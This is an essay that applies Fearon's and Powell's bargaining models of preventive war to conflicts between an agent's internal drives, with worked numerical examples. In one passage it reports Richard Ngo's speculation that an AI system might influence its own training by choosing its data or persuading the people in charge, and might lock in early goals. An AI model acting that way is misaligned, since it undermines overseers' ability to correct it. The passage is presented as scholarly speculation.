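# Anticipated power shifts and preventive conflict among an agent's internal drives

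## Why parties that could agree sometimes fight

Philosophers and economists have long described a single person as if made up of several parties with different aims. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse even if he later changes his mind and asks her to agree.

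Philosophers dispute whether he may do this. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that on Parfit's own principles one self cannot bind another by a promise, so the young man has no right to sign away what the older man will inherit. The case also raises a separate question of strategy. Parfit does not discuss a compromise, but the family could, for example, keep a quarter of the income from the land and give the peasants the rest. However, the young man expects that his older self will hold the estates, no longer care about socialism and be able to keep everything, so he acts now, while his position is stronger, instead of settling for a compromise.

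A bargaining model generalizes this case by dividing an agent into *drives*, parts that each have their own goal and are treated as parties competing for control of behaviour. Two drives are enough here. The *dominant drive*, D, has more influence now and expects to lose some of it; in Parfit's case, this is the socialist ideal. The *rising drive*, R, will probably gain influence; in Parfit's case, this is the wish to keep the land. Saying that a drive "accepts" or "expects" something is shorthand for what would serve its goal, and does not imply that the drive is a person inside the head. How closely real drives resemble bargaining parties is open to question, and a review of Thomas Schelling's work in Partisan Review (1984) pointed out that successive selves "cannot sit down to talk".

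The drives divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period, such as a year. R gets a share x and D gets the remaining 1 − x. For the Russian, the benefits are a year's income from the estates. He keeps x, and the peasants get 1 − x.

The habit of describing inner conflict in the language of strategy comes partly from the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling became known for his work on threats and commitments between states. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces how, by the mid-1970s, Schelling had applied the same tactics to people trying to control themselves. The typical case in *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) is a smoker who behaves as if two selves were constantly competing for control, one wanting clean lungs and the other adoring tobacco. The psychiatrist George Ainslie went further in *Sophisticated Bargaining among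 Internal Interests* (Ainslie, 2012), describing the will itself as "a bargaining situation, not an organ", whose parties are in a state of limited warfare, sharing some goals and conflicting over others.

The results that matter most for rising and declining drives come from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who asked why states go to war. Powell also applied the reasoning to factions inside a state. Neither applied it to drives, so that application needs its own defence. The figures for the Russian below are invented to illustrate that application.

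### The puzzle of costly conflict

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that explaining a war requires identifying what stopped the two sides from agreeing. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, so each would be better off if they could agree in advance on roughly the result the war would bring. Many scholars had explained war by noting that leaders may expect to gain more than they lose, but this does not explain why they fight instead of settling.

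Fearon illustrates the point with two players who have $100 to divide. They can either agree on a split or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

Among drives, the counterpart of war is *suppression*, a costly act by which one drive tries to remove or disable another for good. The young Russian's document is an attempt at it. The attempt might fail, because his wife might relent. Two numbers describe the struggle that follows:

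- p is R's chance of winning it. The *influence*, or power, of a drive is what it could secure for itself by a struggle, so a higher p means a more powerful R.
- d is the *cost of suppression*, the fraction of the benefits that the struggle destroys. Lawyers' fees and years of neglect on the estates would count towards it.

The winner takes everything that is left and the loser gets nothing. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), uses this set-up for states, and it carries over directly. Let p = 0.2 and d = 0.2, and suppose for now that there is only one year's income to divide. A struggle is then worth

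- to R: p(1 − d) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- to D: (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

These add up to 0.80 because the struggle destroys the other 0.20. R does better by agreeing than by fighting if its share is above 0.16. D does better if R's share is below 0.36, since D then keeps more than 0.64. Both drives therefore do better with any share for R between 0.16 and 0.36 than with a struggle. For example, if the Russian keeps a quarter of the income, R gets 0.25 instead of 0.16 and D gets 0.75 instead of 0.64.

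In general, the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is d, so a more destructive struggle leaves more room for agreement. The range exists no matter how strong R is. If R's chance of winning were 0.9, R would need 0.72 of the income to be as well off as in a struggle. D would still keep 0.28, which is more than the 0.08 it could expect from fighting.

Suppose the present division gives R only 0.05, with p back at 0.2. R would rather fight than accept that. D can prevent a fight by raising R's share to 0.16, which makes R indifferent between accepting and fighting, and D keeps 0.84. D gets everything saved by not fighting. Powell concludes that in a single round between parties who know each other's position, the side facing a demand always does better to concede enough to avoid a fight, however much that is. If suppression ever makes sense for a drive, the reason must be something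 this simple case leaves out.

### Three candidate explanations

Fearon considers three things that might stand in the way of agreement: private information, indivisible goods and commitment problems.

*Private information* is knowledge that one side has and the other lacks, such as how strong it is or how much harm it would suffer from fighting. Suppose D puts R's chance of winning at 0.2, while R puts it at 0.5. R will hold out for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and D for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Together they want 1.04, but there is only 1 to share, so no division satisfies both.

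A difference of opinion about who would win does not by itself explain a war, because the two sides could share what they know. Fearon argues that each has a reason to mislead the other, by exaggerating its strength to get better terms or by hiding it to keep an advantage in the fight. His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies but could not use it to persuade the Russians. They had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

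A model with *complete information* removes this obstacle by assumption. Both parties know the chances, the losses from fighting and each other's aims, and each knows that the other knows them. Both therefore use the same value of p, so their minimum demands cannot add up to more than there is to divide. Neither side can gain by bluffing. Any struggle that still breaks out in such a model must have a cause other than ignorance.

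Powell makes this assumption to see what else can cause a war, not because he thinks states are well informed. He has historical reasons to think that something else does. Fearon had observed that after a few years of civil war both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength, yet many such wars go on for much longer. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but it went to war in 1939 after it had become more confident about them and concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him. Models in which only uncertainty causes war do not explain that sequence well.

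*Indivisible goods* are things that the parties cannot share. Two princes cannot both sit on the throne of Spain, and a dispute over that throne helped to bring on the Franco-Prussian War. If every possible outcome gives one side everything, there may be no outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon accepts the logic but finds this explanation less compelling than the other two. Most disputes involve several issues, and a side that gives way on one can get something on another. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allot construction contracts.

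Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation. A struggle over something indivisible is in effect a lottery, and a wasteful one. In the running example, the two drives could instead draw lots, with R having a one-in-five chance of winning. The draw is worth 0.2 to R and 0.8 to D, against 0.16 and 0.64 from a struggle, so both should prefer it. But the loser may refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves the parties to a lawsuit money only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. The argument seems at least as strong for drives, since a man who draws lots over whether to emigrate, and draws "stay", may want to leave just as much the next morning.

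That leaves the *commitment problem*, a failure to agree that arises because a party would later gain by breaking its promise and nothing stops it. Fearon pictures two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, even though both prefer it to a duel and they understand each other perfectly.

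One kind of commitment problem arises when power is about to shift. In a *preventive conflict*, one side suppresses the other now because it expects a worse bargain later. Fearon points out that a rival's growing strength is not reason enough for a preventive war, though people often treat it that way. The rising side does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions, both now and later. To explain preventive war, we therefore need to know why the declining side might not be able to rely on those concessions.

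### Bargaining over a future

The model needs many rounds because a single round leaves no room for promises about the future. In Powell's version, the parties divide a new benefit in every period and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either party can use its power at any time to secure an expected share of all future benefits. Using power destroys some of those benefits, and the amount each party could secure changes over time. Powell found this structure in existing models of coups, civil wars, wars between states, and the bureaucratic protection of policies from political opponents.

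The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a drive gives to the next period relative to this one. A higher δ means a more patient drive. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and a benefit of 1 the year after counts as 0.81. A benefit of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10.

The *lock-in payoff*, M, is the expected total that a drive can guarantee itself from now on, whatever the other does. In this model it is the value of a struggle counted over the whole future, since the winner controls every later period and the fraction d is lost from each. With p and d both at 0.2 and δ at 0.9, R's lock-in payoff is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 and D's is 0.64 × 10 = 6.4. No agreement can hold a drive below its lock-in payoff for long, because the drive could do better by fighting.

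The *bargaining surplus* is the total to be divided minus the sum of the two lock-in payoffs. Here it is 10 − (1.6 + 6.4) = 2. Fighting would waste this amount, and it is what the drives have to bargain over.

A promise is *credible* if, when the time comes, the party making it will do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it. R will not accept less than its own lock-in payoff, so the most it can credibly promise D from next year onwards is the total minus that payoff. If R's influence stays the same, this maximum is 10 − 1.6 = 8.4, measured from next year. D could secure only 6.4 by fighting then, which leaves ample room for a deal. If R's influence is going to grow, its lock-in payoff will grow too, and the maximum will fall. R may sincerely offer more than that today, but D cannot rely on the offer because by next year R will have no reason to honour it. If the rise is large and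 quick enough, the most R can credibly offer is less than D could secure by fighting at once.

The question is therefore when a dominant drive has reason to suppress a rising one, even though both know all the facts and some division would leave both better off. Two further questions are whether a slow rise removes that reason and which arrangements could make the rising drive's promises reliable.

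## Deciding whether an agent's drives can be treated as bargaining parties

Fearon and Powell could take a good deal for granted about states. Governments pursue aims that last for years, estimate how strong a neighbour will become, hand over territory to avoid a war and sometimes conquer a rival for good. A craving for cigarettes may be able to do none of this. Five questions help to decide whether the bargaining model suits a particular pair of drives:

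1. Does each drive have a stable goal?
2. Does its influence change in a predictable way?
3. Can it act on a forecast?
4. Can it make concessions?
5. Can it disable its rival lastingly, and at what cost?

The questions follow from the quantities in Fearon and Powell's model, though neither of them drew up such a list. For example, a drive without a stable goal has no payoff to measure, and a drive that can never disable its rival cannot lock in an advantage.

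### Stable goals and predictable influence

The socialist ideal of Parfit's young Russian has a lock-in payoff of 6.4 only if income for the peasants counts as a gain by the same standard in thirty years as it does now. But a person can stop believing in what a goal depends on. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest aim is to get his soul into heaven, and who later concludes that souls and heaven do not exist. He may drop the aim or adopt a related one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. A model of conflict misdescribes this case, because the believer changed his mind without a rival drive defeating the old one. Similarly, if the Russian were going to abandon socialism because he had discovered that it harmed the peasants, his younger self would have had much less reason to bind him.

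Influence must also change in a foreseeable direction, because a drive whose strength merely fluctuates gives its rival no reason to act early. Suppose that R's chance of winning is 0.2 today and that from next year it will be either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal odds. R's lock-in payoff will then be either 0.8 or 2.4. The average is 1.6, the same as now, so D has no more reason to fight than if R's influence were fixed.

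Some rises in a drive's power are easy to foresee. The Russian, for example, knows roughly when he will inherit. A change of setting can also shift influence, as in a case from *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post written at MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. Bob thinks of himself both as a vegan and as a good member of his family. His veganism guides his daily shopping, where his family hardly matters, but his loyalty to his family becomes more prominent when he visits his home town. He could predict the date of this shift from his travel plans. The post defines *salience* as how consistently a preference comes up in someone's thinking, and treats it as part of that preference's power over other preferences.

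### Ainslie's account of temporary preferences

Ainslie has a more general reason to expect shifts in influence, because in his theory the approach of a reward is enough to cause one.

Ainslie (2006), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, starts from the way people and animals value rewards that they have to wait for. Economists usually assume *exponential discounting*, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its remaining value with every further day of delay. The discount factor δ works like this. Ainslie argues instead for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls roughly in inverse proportion to the delay:

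V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of the reward, A its size, D the delay and k a measure of impatience. Value drops steeply over the first few days of waiting and much more slowly after that.

Suppose a student can either go to a party on Friday evening, which is worth 4 to her, or stay in and study for a test on Monday evening, on which a good result is worth 10. Let k be 1 per day. The table compares her valuations with those of an exponential discounter who discounts rewards by a tenth for each day of delay.

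| When she compares them | Party (hyperbolic) | Test (hyperbolic) | Party (exponential) | Test (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the party | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 2.54 |
| Three days before | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.92 | 5.31 |
| One day before | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 6.56 |
| Friday evening | 4.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 7.29 |

Until Thursday evening the hyperbolic student prefers to study. Then the two values cross, and by Friday the party is worth 4 to the student and the test 2.5. The exponential discounter always prefers to study, because the test is always worth about 1.8 times as much as the party. Ainslie calls a reversal like the student's, which requires no new information, a *temporary preference*.

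A more familiar explanation is that a cue, such as the sound of music from next door, suddenly increases the appetite. Ainslie doubts that cues are a sufficient explanation. Almost every reward comes with cues, and people learn which cues go with which rewards. A student who has been to many parties should therefore anticipate the pull of the music, and the party would then look better all week, not only on Friday.

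Ainslie groups the behaviours that a particular reward has taught a person into an *interest*, which corresponds closely to a drive and competes with other interests for control. In *The Elementary Interaction of Interests* (2001), a chapter of his book *Breakdown of Will*, he points out that an interest cannot get rid of a competitor simply by offering more reward, since the competitor may undo the choice once it becomes dominant. An interest has to hold off its rivals for long enough to collect its reward. On Wednesday the student's interest in the test is ahead, but it gets no reward if she goes out on Friday. To prevent this, she might promise a friend that they will study together on Friday, so that going out would mean letting the friend down.

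Ainslie concludes that the currently dominant option must include a way to forestall incompatible options that are likely to take over later. He calls this "limited warfare" among successive motivational states. On Friday evening the test is still worth 2.5 to the student, so her goals then partly overlap with her goals on Wednesday.

This comes close to preventive conflict, since one drive acts against another because of what the other will do later. But the student's interest in the test needs protection only until the weekend is over, and the student can party again next week. Most forestalling of this kind is too temporary to count as suppression. Ainslie's "must" also doesn't depend on a calculation like Powell's, since an interest that fails to protect its reward goes unrewarded and eventually dies out.

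Some economists have questioned the evidence for hyperbolic discounting. In *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?* (2005), Harrison and Lau argued that many experiments had confused impatience with distrust. If an experimenter offers one sum now and another later, the subject may prefer the first because she doubts that the second will arrive. Delaying both payments largely removes this difference in trust. In an experiment by Coller and Williams that Harrison and Lau reanalysed, leaving out the initial delay raised the measured discount rates by 28 percentage points on average, although the confidence interval ran from 3 to 52. When Harrison and colleagues delayed both payments in a large field experiment in Denmark, the rates hardly varied with the length of the wait, as exponential discounting predicts.

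In *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), Ainslie still called the evidence for hyperbolic discounting "overwhelming". He reported in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021) that none of 26 commentators seemed to dispute it, though some thought that other models, such as one that treats delay as risk, made the same predictions. People who comment on a theory of willpower are not a random sample of experts. Ainslie also has results from animals, which do not try to look rational for an experimenter. In some of these results, the animals chose to remove a temptation in advance.

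The bargaining model does not depend on who is right in this dispute, because it requires a predictable shift in power, whatever the cause. If Harrison and Lau are right, the party will not become more powerful just because Friday is approaching, so anyone who applies the model must identify another cause, such as an inheritance or a visit home.

### Acting on a forecast

A foreseeable shift creates a preventive motive only if something in the agent can respond to it beforehand. This is easy to imagine in the case of the young Russian, who thinks about his future and instructs a lawyer, using his whole intelligence to serve his socialist ideal.

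Ainslie describes how habits of self-control can also develop with less thought, by trial and error, because behaviour that protects a larger, later reward eventually earns that reward. The student might learn to leave her phone in another room on Fridays without reasoning about her future preferences. Because trial and error needs repetition, it could work for weekly parties but not for the Russian's inheritance, which will come only once. For a single, unprecedented shift, the person's planning has to serve D's goal.

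How people use forecasts of their own behaviour is also unclear. Bulley and Schacter (2022) find Ainslie's account of willpower compelling but say it leaves the mental mechanisms of self-prediction ambiguous, partly because the evidence is missing. They want testable mechanisms. Until someone supplies them, it is safest to apply the model where the planning is visible, as in a legal document or a promise to a friend.

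Sometimes only one of the drives can look ahead. A comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes someone who got drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning. Her wish to be productive has a reason to disempower her wish to drink, for instance by committing her not to drink again. The wish to drink is too short-sighted to resist, because it gives little weight to future parties. The commenter infers that the long-term motive should eventually win, then asks why so many people keep drinking for years. One suggestion is that the wish to drink is hard to suppress completely while friends and advertising keep reviving it. It may also become less short-sighted as people build partying into their identity.

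If the dominant drive can plan and the rising one cannot, the rising drive puts up little resistance to being suppressed, but it cannot offer anything in advance to avert suppression. If the dominant drive is short-sighted, no preventive conflict occurs, however fast its rival is growing. The rival takes over, as work often takes over from a student's pleasures without the student deciding to give them up.

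### Ngo's coalitional frame

Ngo asks similar questions about artificial agents. *Coalitional agency* is part of a sequence in which he argues that the goals of increasingly intelligent AI systems may become more and more systematic, until a system pursues one simple goal above all else. One thing that might prevent this is that the existing goals resist. His *coalitional frame* for studying that possibility rests on three assumptions:

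- Goals behave like subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation well enough to protect themselves.
- The agent has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how the others develop.
- Outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect the bargaining positions of its goals and how easily those goals can make binding agreements.

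Ngo has doubts about each of them. It is debatable whether AI systems understand their own situation, and more speculative to say that parts of them do. He finds such understanding plausible for high-level parts, such as one that corresponds to a broad worldview, and less plausible the lower-level the part is. This is a useful guide for people too, since a political ideal can plausibly act on a forecast but a reflex cannot.

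Ngo doubts the second assumption because a training algorithm changes an AI system without its consent, so bargaining may have no effect. He replies that in the long run a system might influence its own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge. For the third assumption, he asks what would make an agreement between subagents binding when nothing outside enforces it, which is the commitment problem again. Later versions of an agent may face great pressure to break a promise that an earlier, badly mistaken version made, and the earlier version may not be clever enough to predict whether they will keep it. Ngo places some hope in self-trust.

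Ngo calls the whole frame "speculative and vague", so it is not evidence that drives bargain. It does suggest two ways influence could work. A simple goal might keep its influence over much cleverer ones because it locked that influence in early, as Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does. And a part of an AI system that shares human aims might gain influence because it *could* warn people about the other parts, even if it never does. Similarly, in the bargaining model, a drive's share depends on what it could win in a struggle, and it doesn't have to start one.

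### Making concessions

A settlement is possible only if one drive can give up something that the other can use. In the post's example, Bob is a vegan whose family cooks chicken for Christmas dinner. He can either eat it and violate his veganism or refuse it and offend his family. Afterwards, he may feel guilty about whichever preference lost and try to make up for it in another way. If he ate the chicken, he may donate to an animal charity, and if he refused, he may take extra trouble to show his family that he is grateful. The dinner can't be divided, but it becomes part of a larger exchange, much as Fearon thought states could trade one issue against another.

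Bob might also decide that his family are disappointing and care less about pleasing them. The post counts this as a loss of power for the family preference. The case is invented, and someone who saw Bob as a single person with two values would predict the same donation, so it shows only what a concession between drives could look like.

Some drives seem unable to accept a partial share. Many recovering alcoholics believe that one drink will lead to ten. If they are right, the wish to drink cannot be held to a small share, and the running example's division of 0.16 for R and 0.84 for D is not available to them. Any conflict would then have a simpler cause than a shift in power, because there would be no stable agreement for the rising drive to break. Ainslie's observations on dieting show that whether a small share stays small can depend on how the person interprets it. A dieter who eats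 freely at Thanksgiving is less likely to treat the meal as a precedent than one who eats freely on an ordinary Tuesday, so a diet can survive an exception that is easy to recognise.

### Three forms of suppression

In his book *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche lists six ways to fight a violent impulse. A person can

- avoid every occasion for satisfying it until it weakens
- satisfy it only at fixed times
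- indulge it until it disgusts him
- link it to a painful thought
- turn his energy elsewhere, either by taking on a hard task or by feeding a different impulse
- weaken his whole body and mind, as ascetics do.

At the end of the passage, section 109, Nietzsche claims that when we imagine that *we* object to the impulse, it is "merely one impulse which is complaining of another", and that the intellect is a blind instrument of the complaining impulse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* accordingly describes his idea of the self as a dynamic organization of competing drives.

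Satisfying an impulse only at fixed times is closer to a peace settlement than to a fight. Someone who drinks wine only on Saturdays and Sundays gives the drive to drink two days in seven, a share of 0.29, which is within the range of 0.16 to 0.36 that both drives prefer to a struggle. Nietzsche thought that such a schedule might prepare the way for complete abstinence, in which case the settlement would be a first step in the struggle.

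The other methods, together with the Russian's document, suggest that suppression can take three forms, depending on what it does to the rival.

One option is to weaken the rival, R. A man who has quit smoking, for example, stays away from the bars where he used to smoke so that the craving fades. This lowers R's chance of winning any later struggle, but it can be slow. According to Ainslie, an appetite keeps returning in places where a person has given in even occasionally, and it fades only after a great many refusals. Where someone never gives in, the craving may not arise at all. He cites a report that Orthodox Jews who smoke do not crave cigarettes on the Sabbath.

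One drive can also suppress a rival by fixing a policy that the rival cannot undo. Suppose a gambler asks a casino to bar him for life. He may want to play as much as ever, but the wish no longer controls what happens. The Russian's document is meant to work in the same way, but its obvious weak point is that it depends on his wife. This form of suppression also reduces flexibility, since the gambler cannot go to the casino even if his friends hold a wedding party there.

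The third is to use up what the rival would need. Suppose a violinist decides to become a doctor and fears she will be tempted back to music. She spends all her savings on medical school, so they can no longer pay for several years of practice and auditions. Nietzsche's advice to feed a different impulse works the same way, because the favoured impulse consumes energy that the dangerous one would have used. His method may have a less lasting effect than spending the savings, since a night's sleep may restore the energy.

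The share of future benefits that suppression destroys, d, varies widely between methods. Nietzsche warns that people who try to cure an impulse by indulging it usually end up like a rider who rides his horse to death. An ascetic who starves himself also damages every other part of his life. In the running example, D's lock-in payoff is 6.4 when the struggle destroys a fifth of all future benefits. If it destroyed three fifths, the payoff would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2, and D would accept a much worse bargain before resorting to lock-in.

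Suppression also has to last. Looking away from a temptation works too briefly to qualify, and Ainslie compares it to holding one's breath. Suppose D could disable R for only three years. With δ at 0.9, that control would be worth 0.64 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 1.73, and D would then have to fight again or settle. Where every method wears off this quickly, a drive can gain little lasting advantage, and its efforts against a rival are better described as repeated, temporary restraint.

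### Prediction without bargaining

Even if a pair of drives passes all five checks, critics can still deny that anything inside a person *bargains*. Unlike negotiators at a peace conference, the student on Wednesday and the student on Friday never meet. A careful version of this objection appeared in the 2005 commentary on Ainslie's work. According to this version, part of a commitment's force does come from what a present action predicts about future ones, but that can be true without any analogy to bargaining between people. It also holds that the picture of the will as a competition is unconvincing, whether the competitors are interests or short-lived selves.

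Ainslie concedes that a later self "can never literally retaliate against an earlier one", so successive selves cannot play an ordinary repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. He replies that self-prediction can take the place of retaliation. If a dieter breaks her diet today, she has less reason to believe that the diet will succeed, and so less to lose by breaking it again tomorrow. The prospect of further lapses acts as a penalty on the first one.

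This penalty works because the discount curve is hyperbolic. Suppose the student faces a party every Friday and a test every Monday for ten weeks, and takes tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on the other Fridays. Tonight's party alone is worth 4 to her now, and Monday's test is worth 2.5. But the ten parties together are worth 5.50 and the ten test results 5.66, so she stays in. Adding up the series would not change an exponential discounter's choice, because the test is ahead by the same ratio every week.

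At a conference in 2003, Ainslie illustrated the reasoning with an imaginary game show. He would go along the rows of the audience, and each person would say "cooperate" or "defect". A defector would receive one euro. A cooperator would earn ten cents for herself and ten cents for everybody else in the room. The game would end at an unpredictable point after at least twenty players. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so she gains only if it leads at least ten later players to switch from defecting to cooperating. Nobody can punish her for defecting, because she plays only once, so her only reason to cooperate is the example she sets.

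Ainslie makes the point about a single person with a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. Abstaining is worth the effort only when the future is in doubt, so he concludes that today's choice matters as a precedent.

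The argument is persuasive about precedents, but the critic had already granted that present actions predict future ones. Nobody in the angel story makes an offer that somebody else could turn down, though Ainslie's theory may not require such offers. Ainslie and Gault (1997), in *Intention isn't indivisible*, deny that the bargaining model entails an interaction between parts of a person. Ross and Spurrett, in *Behavioral (pico)economics and the brain sciences* (2005), likewise think interests are less likely to have a particular location in the brain than the processes that estimate value are. On this reading, "bargaining" describes a pattern in which each choice depends on a forecast of the others.

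Such a pattern is enough for half of the power-shift model. A dominant drive needs only a forecast of its rival's behaviour to have a reason to suppress it, just as a farmer needs only a flood forecast to have a reason to build a dyke. But without bargaining, the drives cannot agree on a peaceful alternative. In the running example, R could credibly promise D as much as 8.4 from next year onwards if R's influence stayed the same. Suppose instead that R can promise nothing and will take half of the income every year. D can then expect only 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than the 6.4 it could secure by fighting, so it suppresses R even though R's power is not growing. If the critics are right, then, suppression should be more common than the bargaining model predicts, and not every case will be due to a shift in power.

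Philosophers have separately questioned whether a later self has any reason to keep an earlier bargain. Thoma (2016), in *Negotiating with myself*, asks why someone who has already arrived at a conference should not go and enjoy the city instead. This is a serious problem for theories that explain willpower as a bargain. It is closer to a premise of the power-shift model, because Fearon and Powell describe exactly this kind of party, one that has already received its side of a deal and has no reason to deliver the other.

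### Korsgaard's objection to inner combat

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2008) rejects the picture of forces fighting inside a person, whether or not they bargain. She calls this picture the "Combat Model" and attributes it to Hume. In it, reason and passion are independent sources of motivation that struggle for control. She contrasts it with the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant and in which reason and passion have different jobs. Roughly, appetite makes proposals and reason decides whether to adopt them. On this view, an action belongs to a person because it comes from her constitution as a whole. If hunger merely overpowers caution, that is an event inside her, and it is doubtful whether she has acted.

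In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard gives this unity a practical basis. You may want to do many things, but you do one rather than another, so the conflicts must somehow be resolved. You can think of yourself as one agent without a theory of what a self is made of.

Korsgaard's view matters for predicting which action will occur, so a defender of the bargaining model could not set it aside as only an explanation of what makes an action someone's own. Members of a parliament may quarrel bitterly over a budget, but they accept the vote and do not raise armies. If reason works like this in a person, it enforces the rising drive's promises, as a sheriff would have done for Fearon's gunslingers. The other drives can then rely on those promises, and the commitment problem disappears.

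Ainslie would ask what gives reason that authority. He objects to psychologists who think of willpower as a strength that helps the weaker side, because something must decide which side to help and nothing stops the tempting option from taking the strength over. In his own theory, the self that seems to rule is a product of the competition, like a market price that no trader sets. This challenge has force, but it proves less than he wants, because a country's constitution also depends on its citizens' willingness to obey it and still changes what they do.

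The two accounts are hard to tell apart when a resolution succeeds. If the student stays in on Friday, Korsgaard can attribute this to her decision, and Ainslie can attribute it to the other nine weeks. Ainslie's theory is more informative about failure, because it predicts that the student is most likely to give in on an evening she can excuse as an exception, such as a friend's birthday.

Neither Korsgaard's account nor Ferrero's solves the young Russian's problem. Korsgaard shows how a person can be united at the moment of acting, but the older landowner may be perfectly united. He has reflected, he no longer cares about socialism, and he keeps the land. His conflict is with his younger self, who was equally sure. Ferrero argues in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that people engaged in a long activity can usually rely on their own future cooperation, without having to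 goad or manipulate themselves, because they expect to go on approving of what they are doing. The young Russian expects to stop approving, so the bargaining model suits him better than it suits Bob, who can weigh his two loyalties together and make one decision.

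## Testing one sudden shift in influence

Suppose the young Russian will inherit in exactly one year, and until then a trustee pays out the income from the estates as he directs. This year R, the wish to keep the land, has a probability p = 0.2 of winning a struggle against D, the socialist ideal. Next year he will hold the land and his ideals will have faded, so p will jump to 0.8 and stay there. Both drives can foresee this. D can either suppress R this year or accept the best peace that R can credibly offer.

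The cost of suppression, d, is still 0.2. From here on, the discount factor δ is 0.96 instead of 0.9. This makes both drives more patient, so a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 25 instead of 10.

### Fearon's condition

A two-year version needs little algebra. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, slides for a 2023 course on international relations, the rising side makes a demand in each round, and the declining side either accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight takes everything from then on. Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2 and next year counts as much as this year.

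If D fights this year, it can expect 0.8 in each of the two years, minus the cost of 0.2, for a total of 1.4. If D waits, a fight next year will be worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to it, so R can demand all of that year's income and D will have no reason to resist. The most D can get by waiting is therefore all of this year's income, which is 1 and less than 1.4.

In this version, D fights whenever R's chance of winning more than doubles. The size of D's losses from fighting doesn't affect this rule, because D bears them either way. D suffers them directly if it fights now, and if it waits, R can demand more next year because R knows what D would lose by resisting.

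Fearon's model has the same structure but continues forever and includes discounting. R's chance of winning is p₁ this year and p₂ in every later year, and a fight has a one-off cost c (Fearon's cB) to the declining side. His condition follows in five steps.

1. From next year on, a fight is worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c to D. R demands the share x₂ that makes D just willing to accept, so (1 − x₂)/(1 − δ) = (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. This gives x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ).
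2. The most R can do for D this year is to demand nothing. Peace is then worth 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ) to D.
3. Fighting this year is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. D fights if this is more than peace is worth.
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns the comparison into 1 − p₁ − c(1 − δ) > 1 − δx₂.
5. Substituting for x₂ and rearranging gives **δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**.

The left side measures how far R's chance of winning will rise, with next year's chance discounted. The right side is small for a patient drive, for the same reason that c dropped out of the two-year version. D loses c today by fighting, or the equivalent of c a year later by giving in, so its net loss from fighting now is only c − δc. The second factor of 1 − δ converts that difference into a yearly amount.

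If a struggle destroyed a fifth of the 20 that D expects in the running example, D's loss, c, would be 4. R would then demand 0.8 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.96 of the income from next year on. Peace would be worth 1 + 0.96 × 0.04 × 25 = 1.96 to D, and fighting would be worth 20 − 4 = 16. The condition holds easily, since 0.568 is far greater than 0.0064. The formula applies only while R's demand is below the whole income, which here means c must be less than 5. Above that, R takes everything next year, and D fights as long as 20 − c is more than the 1 it can have this year.

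### The fear of a worse peace

In this model, if D does not attack now, R makes a larger demand next year, D accepts it, and neither side fights after that. Fearon stresses that this differs from the usual account. In his, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and it may not fear being attacked at all.

His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to demand a higher price from Americans, though it would not have invaded the United States. People could predict that fewer competing sellers would mean higher oil prices without knowing Saddam Hussein's intentions.

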